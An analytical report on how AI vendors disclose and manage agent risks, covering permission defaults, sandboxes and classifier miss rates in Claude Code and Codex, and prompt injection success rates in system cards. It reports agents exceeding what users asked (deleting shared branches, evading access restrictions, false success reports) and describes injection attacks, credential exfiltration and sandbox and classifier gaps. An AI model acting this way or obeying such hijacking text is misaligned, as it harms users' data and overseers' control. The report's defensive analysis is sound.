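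Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor had no AI content in its policy, but it patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Proactive vendors can also exclude a lot. OpenAI was in this group because it offered a separate channel for reporting problems with its models, but at the time it paid nothing for those reports. The totals also don't match, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the researchers counted only 48 vendors whose policies mention AI.

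Companies were already changing their profiles while the researchers collected them. At least 20 companies changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, seven of them addressing AI flaws for the first time. Google's separate AI programme, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's switch to a paid bounty all came later. The share of vendors that mention AI is probably well above 18% now, though no newer count on this scale confirms it.

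### Incidents and research compared with the policies

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports, to check whether policies covered the harms that AI products were causing. From 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they kept the 320 that involved 47 of the vendors they studied. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Another 25% were failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves, the category closest to an agent's own mistakes.

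This comparison provides little evidence about tool-using agents. The incident data end a month before OpenAI published its safety report on Operator, so most of the cases concern older kinds of AI. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults people than about a data leak that a vendor fixed quietly.

The researchers also sorted 260 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at four leading computer security conferences. Most of these papers, like most of the policies, dealt with technical attacks rather than harmful content. Vendors were slow to add some of these attacks to their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

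The delay was shorter for prompt injection. Piao and colleagues date its first mention in a policy to 2020, by the software company Asana, but that date may be wrong because wide public discussion began only in late 2022. They add that a late mention doesn't prove a late response, because vendors may have accepted such reports under their general rules.

### What developers of deployed agents disclose

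The AI Agent Index covers what developers publish about their safeguards and tests. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each can act with limited supervision, needs no programming skill to set up, and has either a large audience or a major developer. Twelve are chat applications such as ChatGPT agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

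For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, and a second person checked every entry. They ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Has a bug bounty or disclosure programme | 18 |
| Documents a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
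| Has known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |
| Has a safety report specific to the agent | 4 |
| Has documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms had the largest share of safety entries without public information, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat applications at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

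Developers reported capability benchmark results for nine agents, but safety evaluations of agents were rarer. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had one: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of other agents often rely on tests of the underlying model, which don't cover the tools, memory and permissions that the product adds. Even the count of four is generous, because for Claude Code the Index cites the safety report on the underlying model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents.

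A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network and commands a program can reach, so it can contain both a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. Nine of the 30 agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents, had a documented sandbox or virtual machine. Some of the other 21 may have undocumented sandboxes. For seven of the 13 business platforms, developers described safeguards that customers could set up but no sandboxing or other containment, which passes part of the risk to the customer. HubSpot, which develops one of these platforms, said that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

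The incident count combines different risks. The entry for Claude Code refers to a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers used the agent as a tool, while the entries for Comet concern web pages that could hijack a user's browser. Only two of the eight affected agents are browsers, although Staufer and colleagues describe incidents as concentrated in browser agents. The share affected is higher among browser agents (two of five) than among the others (six of 25), but with numbers this small, one more report could change the comparison. Popular products also attract more researchers looking for flaws.

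Later surveys are narrower. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, checked the documentation of 11 agent products and one testing system for a safeguard against false reports of success. With this safeguard, the software around the model doesn't accept a task as finished until it has evidence, such as a passing test or a record of the changed files. Only two of the 12 had anything like this in their documentation. The researchers had a reason to look for gaps, since the paper argues that such checks should be standard, but they published how they classified each case.

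*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed researchers to publish their findings. It found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Outsiders can therefore see the rules for reporting much more clearly than what companies decide after receiving a report.

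### Terms of service and hidden instructions

Even when a vendor has no policy on a risk, its contract usually covers the consequences. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for checking it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) similarly found that the terms of general AI services all made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's requirements.

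Some terms cover what an agent does as well as the text it produces. Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include software manipulation and say that users rely on them at their own risk. They also cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against legal claims over output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Treude observes that such terms treat anything an agent does as the user's own use, however little the user supervised it. In this report's terms, the provider has passed the risk to the user without having to name it. Treude doesn't assess whether courts would enforce these clauses.

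Developers are more specific in their system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of published and leaked prompts, counted 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 were about using tools correctly, 478 were about handling files and code safely, and only 56 were about harmful content.

The study also compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions. Rules about tools made up an average of 17% of the classified words in the published prompts and 57% in the leaked ones. Leaked prompts may be incomplete or altered, and these counts don't measure how well a model follows the rules. Still, the comparison suggests that someone who read only the published versions would miss many of the instructions meant to keep an agent from misusing its tools.

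### Accidents, poisoned memory and interacting agents

An agent can delete a database without anyone attacking it. It can also save an attacker's instruction in its memory and follow it in a later session, or pass the instruction to another agent. Piao and colleagues named 17 types of AI flaw in their count, and none specifically describes any of these failures. A few policies may still mention them, because the count also has an "others" category with seven entries, and broad types such as data poisoning and system integrity could include some cases.

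The evidence of a gap is strongest for accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of events involving agents, of which 92 (19%) were safety failures with no attacker. That share depends on what people report and what the researchers collected, so it can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for agent security, begin with an attacker.

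A user who suffers such an accident has few obvious places to report it. Longpre and colleagues list the main security programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as covering vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI's separate form for reporting content covered safety incidents. OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty may also accept some accidents. System prompts contain many emphatic rules about files, which suggests that developers know agents can damage a user's work, even where their disclosure policies don't mention this risk.

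The surveys offer only indirect evidence about poisoned memory. The AI Agent Index records what kinds of memory an agent has, but has no separate field for whether the developer tested what happens when an attacker plants something in that memory. Google's reward category for context manipulation, which may cover such attacks, opened after Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies.

Six of the 30 agents in the Index support Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks. All six are business platforms. Neither the Index nor the study of 264 vendors counts how many companies would accept a report that one agent had misled another.

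## What product documentation and default settings allow

Default settings determine what an agent may do for users who don't change them, so they show which risks a company accepts in everyday use. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both edit files and run commands without asking the user each time, but the companies limit the damage in different ways. Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default, and a second model checks risky commands before they run. OpenAI offers a similar check as an option. Both companies warn that such checks will sometimes miss dangerous actions. Unusually, both have published how often this happened in their tests.

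### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. In auto mode, the agent asks much less often, and a classifier model approves or blocks its riskier actions. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data.

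The table compares these defaults with the ones in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to Codex, for someone working on their own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 24 November 2026 (permissions), 21 October 2026 (sandbox) | 7 June 2026 |
| Runs without asking the user | Edits in the project folder, and other actions that the classifier approves | Edits and commands in the project folder |
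| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Network access | Available to commands that the classifier approves | Off for commands; web search uses a stored index |
| Needs the user's approval | Deleting critical folders; the first read outside the project folder | Edits outside the project folder; commands that use the network; tool calls labelled destructive |
| Limits the vendor admits | Auto mode "does not guarantee safety"; the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" | One network check is "best-effort" and does not eliminate the attack it targets |

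The Codex settings are five months older than the Claude Code ones, and OpenAI has released a new version of its automatic reviewer since then. Codex recommends the settings above as the default for folders under version control, where unwanted edits are easy to undo, and read-only access for other folders.

Both companies restrict agents more tightly in some other products. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network to install software. OpenAI then removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folder the user has chosen and any services the user connects.

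GitHub's Copilot reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, but by default it leaves approval to people. If an administrator turns on Copilot approvals, they count towards the number that the project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A project that requires only one approval could then merge a change that no human has reviewed.

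Defaults can also change after users have got used to them. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked. By November, auto mode allowed pushes to the default branch of the project in use, as long as the content broke no other rule. Over the same period, the list of blocked actions grew from just over 20 to more than 40. Some of the new rules apply when Claude controls the Chrome browser. Auto mode then blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or passwords to another site, but allows visits to an address the user named.

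### Permission prompts and allow rules

The software around the model shows a permission prompt and holds the command until the user answers. Anthropic enforces permissions in this software, so text that hijacks the model cannot switch the prompt off. The attacker has to get the user to approve a harmful command instead.

Approval doesn't limit what a command does once it starts. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its own file tools write outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. A user who approves a command to run a project's tests also approves running whatever code the test files contain.

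Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and 97% according to the company's August article. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they read some requests more closely, although they may reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

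Allow rules reduce prompts by approving commands in advance. A narrow rule might approve only the command that runs the tests. A rule that approves every command starting with "python" is far broader, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule that allowed a whole programming language. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

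*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all permission checks. Claude Code still normally asks the user before deleting the home directory, the project folder or another critical location. In a terminal, it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic lets users turn off this prompt too, with a setting whose name contains "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". The check recognises only two deletion commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, and can miss some uses of those, so Anthropic advises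 against relying on it in place of a sandbox.

### Sandboxes and network restrictions

A sandbox works even if nobody notices that a command is dangerous. The operating system blocks any attempt to write outside the permitted folders or connect to a forbidden address. Codex and Claude Code both enforce these limits with Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any programs that a command starts.

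Codex keeps a few folders inside the project read-only, including the one that holds its own settings. Otherwise, a hijacked agent might loosen those settings for the next session.

Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 article, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval. The company still leaves it off by default, and it has gaps when it is on:

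- It covers shell commands only. Claude's own file tools and any connected tool servers run outside it.
- It doesn't run on Windows unless the user installs a Linux layer.
- If it fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In auto mode the classifier decides. If the user has an allow rule for the command, the second attempt runs with no further check.

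Network restrictions are harder to get right, because most useful work involves some outside service. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the name of each destination against a list of approved domains. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary download from a stolen file being sent out. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com can allow data theft, since an attacker can have an account there too. Code in the sandbox may also be able to reach a different site by giving the proxy the name of an approved one. Anthropic missed a version of the shared-domain problem in Cowork, where an attacker could have files sent to their own Anthropic account through an address the product needed to function.

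Codex blocks all network access for commands by default. If the user turns access on, commands can reach any address unless the user also enables a separate proxy. The proxy includes a check meant to stop DNS rebinding, an attack in which a domain name first leads to a harmless public address and then, moments later, to a machine on the user's private network. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort". Codex looks up the address before it allows the connection, but doesn't force the connection to use that address. OpenAI advises anyone who expects this attack to add controls at a lower level of the network.

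A virtual machine is stricter than the sandbox in Claude Code because it runs the agent's code in a separate simulated computer. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. In the original design, no part of the software could let Claude out of it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to let a command run outside. Developers therefore have a weaker default boundary than office workers, on the assumption that they understand what they are approving.

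Anthropic later moved Cowork's local tool servers and the software that runs the model out of the virtual machine. It did so because failures at startup had made the whole product unusable, and some of the tools needed programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine still limits the code that Claude runs. It doesn't protect the files in the chosen folder, although Anthropic offers a setting that lets Claude edit them but not delete them.

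### How a classifier approves actions

Claude Code's auto mode handles each action in a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, such as the one for "python", because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit the project folder. Protected files, such as those that hold Claude Code's settings, go on to the next step.
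3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In the March design, a quick first pass gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. A slower second pass then reconsidered whatever the first had flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

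Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, most of Claude's commands and a file of standing instructions for the project. The classifier doesn't receive web pages, file contents or Claude's explanations, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly and Claude's explanations can't influence its decisions. If a web page hijacks Claude and Claude tries to send a file of passwords to an unknown server, the classifier can still block the command. A separate program scans incoming text for injections and adds a warning for Claude.

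The design also hides useful information from the classifier. If Claude tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or Claude made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better resistance to prompt injection.

If a user tells Claude not to publish anything, the classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block publication. But in long sessions, Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space, which may remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

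The second step leaves the largest gap, because the classifier never reviews ordinary edits to the project. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode with 128 requests that deliberately left the task's scope or risk unclear. Among the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode missed a much larger share of unauthorised ones than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't review such edits. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, which was for its own staff's work.

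Anthropic's bug-bounty policy makes the user responsible for edits in "auto-accept-edits" mode because the user turned the mode on. The policy dates from May 2026 and covers only that older mode. Auto mode became the default three months later, so new users get most of the same unreviewed edits without having turned anything on.

OpenAI's equivalent, which was optional in June, is Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent answers approval requests in place of the user. Its scope is narrower, since it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox and certain calls to connected tools. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

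The Codex sandbox limits the harm that unreviewed commands can do. Claude Code doesn't run commands in a sandbox by default, so if the classifier wrongly approves one, little else on the computer will stop it.

### How often the reviewers miss dangerous actions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published several miss rates. They come from different sets of actions, so the rows below can't be ranked against each other.

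| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic staff had asked for | 17% | March 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | March 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% | April 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories | 0.7% | April 2026 |
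| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% | August 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12%, then 7% after changes | August 2026 |

The 17% is the most informative of these figures because the actions came from real work. Claude took them to complete the user's task, but they went further than the user wanted. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete them from the shared server. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

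The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The figure is also old: Anthropic repeated it in May, as 83% caught, but the August article gave no new result for these actions, and by November a newer model was doing the reviewing. Anthropic's publications don't show whether the rate has since risen or fallen.

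Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's actions in two passes. In testing, the first pass alone missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic could have shipped the stricter first pass alone, but it chose to accept more dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

The August study compared the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

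The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so an extra human check would have added very little in this test. People who see only a few prompts may pay more attention to each, though. The testers were also working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a real database. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 11% figure is weak evidence about the ambiguous cases that caused most of the misses in March.

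Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

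The chance of losing data in an ordinary week depends on both these rates and how often an agent attempts something dangerous, which neither company has published. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but some of those blocks were presumably false alarms.

### Warnings, consent and terms of service

Claude Code transfers risk to the user most clearly in the dialog for `bypassPermissions`, a mode that lets Claude act without permission checks. The first time someone starts an interactive session with this mode enabled, they have to accept responsibility for whatever Claude does in it. Claude Code closes if they decline, and normally doesn't ask again once they accept. Anthropic states that the mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and tells users to use it only in isolated environments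 such as containers.

In Manual mode, Anthropic makes users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. The company's own study suggests that hardly any users do this reliably. They remain responsible, but the approval prompt prevents much less harm than the documentation implies.

Auto mode requires no such acceptance. New users see a notice with a link to the documentation, which advises them to use the mode where they trust the general direction of the work and to keep reviewing sensitive operations. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended isolated environments. Five months later, the company made auto mode the default and left the sandbox off. Under the labels introduced earlier, Anthropic has reduced the risk of a harmful action but has not guaranteed that none will occur. According to *Claude Code Auto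 Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic responded to a report of an attack by calling auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier.

Some of the losses that users should expect appear in warnings about individual settings:

- **Deleted files.** Anthropic tells users to remove the last deletion prompt only where they can afford to lose everything in the environment.
- **Leaked data.** Users of Claude Code's sandbox are responsible for approving only trusted domains. Anthropic adds that any setup with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.
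- **Stolen credentials.** OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside a development container, including the user's Codex login, if Codex runs there with full access.

Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models do more of the security work themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells them to isolate the agent, restrict its network access and protect credentials.

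Terms of service govern liability for losses that no warning mentions. The liability cap that Treude found in Anthropic's consumer terms applies in every permission mode. A company that ran Codex with its sandbox and approvals off might lose OpenAI's protection against legal claims over output, though that protection does not cover a deleted database in any case.

A warning reduces risk only if it changes what people do. The instruction "Keep this mode inside a container" can do that because it names a precaution and comes before the work starts. Claude Code goes further and refuses to run `bypassPermissions` with administrator rights on a Mac or Linux machine unless it detects a sandbox. OpenAI's advice to "use caution" with network access and web search gives users little to act on, and mostly helps the company show later that it mentioned the danger.

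The bypass dialog comes closest to the agreed sharing of risk that ISO 31073 describes, since the user must accept a specific loss of protection. But the consent is weak, because one click can cover years of later sessions and the user has no published estimate of how often things go wrong in that mode.

### Why vendors accept the remaining risk, and what critics answer

Both companies argue that strict prompts make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who get frustrated, switch to full access and lose the sandbox as well as the prompts. They also point to lost work, since an agent that stops every few minutes can't run overnight. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it early may already have been more productive.

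Anthropic wrote in its May article that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that companies lose more by holding back as agents become more capable, so they should deploy them and cap the damage they can do. Both products also let users choose a stricter mode, and OpenAI invites users to adjust the settings to their own risk tolerance.

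Anthropic's case for auto mode changed between March and August. In March it wrote that the mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August announcement compared auto mode with the average user, who turned out to check very little. That is a reasonable basis for a default, but careful reviewers now start in a mode that Anthropic once said might be worse for them. Those who know how can switch back with a keystroke.

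Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", accepts that constant permission prompts don't work. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of a commissioned test in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode. His example of a likely failure is a downloaded package with instructions to fetch model files using a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find, but the command would look like ordinary preparation to a classifier.

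When auto mode launched, Willison objected that it let Claude install a project's listed dependencies, which would leave users unprotected if one of those packages had been compromised. The November rules still allow these installs. He would prefer instead a sandbox that is on by default and uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new tool needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The long list of workarounds in its sandbox documentation supports this. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from it.

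Yet some of the best evidence for Willison's position comes from Anthropic. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

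Codex shows that a company can ship such limits by default and still have a widely used product. OpenAI has not published how many Codex users turn them off.

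## Test results and risk reports that companies publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic include attack success rates for prompt injection. In one test, 0.21% of hidden instructions hijacked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In another, attackers with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success. Neither company appears to have published a rate above which it would withhold a model. Both have also written formal arguments for accepting the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its instructions. Outside evaluators have challenged some of the evidence in those arguments.

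### Attack success rates in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two results for indirect prompt injection. The first comes from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Its attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI models, tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests on Astra while the model wrote code, operated a computer or used other tools. The attacks were meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

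The gap between 0.21% and 8.5% is only partly due to counting 15 attempts instead of one. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries succeeds about 0.6% of the time on each, nearly three times the GPT-Red rate. Astra also had an advantage in the GPT-Red test because OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train Astra. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't say it did the same for indirect injection.

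Most ChatGPT users get a model other than Astra. In October, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna resisted 95.80%. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, a hidden instruction was about 20 times as likely to hijack Luna as Astra.

Anthropic breaks down its results by task type. The figures VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%. The table lists them with OpenAI's results and Anthropic's 2025 figures for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

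| System and date | Task or attack | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Web browsing | 123 test cases | No | Off / on | 23.6% / 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | Yes | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | Yes | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | Yes | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
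| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Average per query | Not specified | Not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | No | On | 8.5% |

Anthropic's later models did better in its prompt injection tests. Digital Applied (2026) quoted a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 called that model the most robust Claude yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

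OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, so none of these rates describes their current best models.

### Claude for Chrome and later browser tests

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome knowing that many attacks would succeed. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), it reported tests with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one test, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% overall, and from 35.7% to zero on a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types.

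Anthropic then offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers as a trial and blocked it from some categories of high-risk site. In November 2025, the company reported an attack success rate of about 1% with Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards, this time against an attacker that adapted. It wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk and opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan.

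In June 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time with Opus 4.8 before safeguards engaged, up from 23.6% in the previous published figure. Anthropic's browser test by then covered 129 environments, so the increase may reflect harder attacks and doesn't show that the agent had become easier to hijack.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

VentureBeat's June comparison covered four companies, and each had published something different. Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and its own browser test. OpenAI reported an internal test of connectors for GPT-5.5. Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Meta had no card for a closed model, but released open models with a set of security tools.

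Even if two companies used the same attacks, other choices would change the result. An agent that can only edit code gives an attacker fewer openings than one that controls a whole screen. The attack success rate after 200 attempts will normally be higher than the rate after one. Some companies test the model alone, while others test the product with its filters on.

Old tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored nearly perfectly on commonly used robustness tests, which was one reason it built a stronger attacker. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the Astra card for the same reason. A company that kept the easy tests could publish better numbers without changing its product.

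Figures from the same company can also be hard to compare. OpenAI tests whether a model respects a warning or an access restriction it meets during a task. In September, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs. In the October figures that 鲍 reported, the rate for the same model was 34%. Between the two reports, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which probably explains the difference.

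A test can include many attacks without much variety among them. Zorz reported that the researchers who found agents easier to hijack after training on more attacks also tested a new defence. Standard attacks got past it less than 0.5% of the time on a public benchmark. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to defend.

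Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack on the same product by the researcher Johann Rehberger, which worked about 60 to 80% of the time in a small number of trials. Rehberger set up a website so that Claude's ordinary attempts to finish the task led it to run his code, and he never asked Claude to do anything harmful.

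Both results can be correct. If the 720 attempts were independent samples of one kind of attack, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If each of the 72 scenarios counts only once, because repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit is about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks outside the tested scenarios, such as Rehberger's.

### Public contests as an outside check

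Contests give a better idea of what determined people can do, because participants can keep changing their attacks. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one that Gray Swan ran with the British and American government institutes for AI security. To win, an attacker had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. According to the paper, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the contest, so it was not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested.

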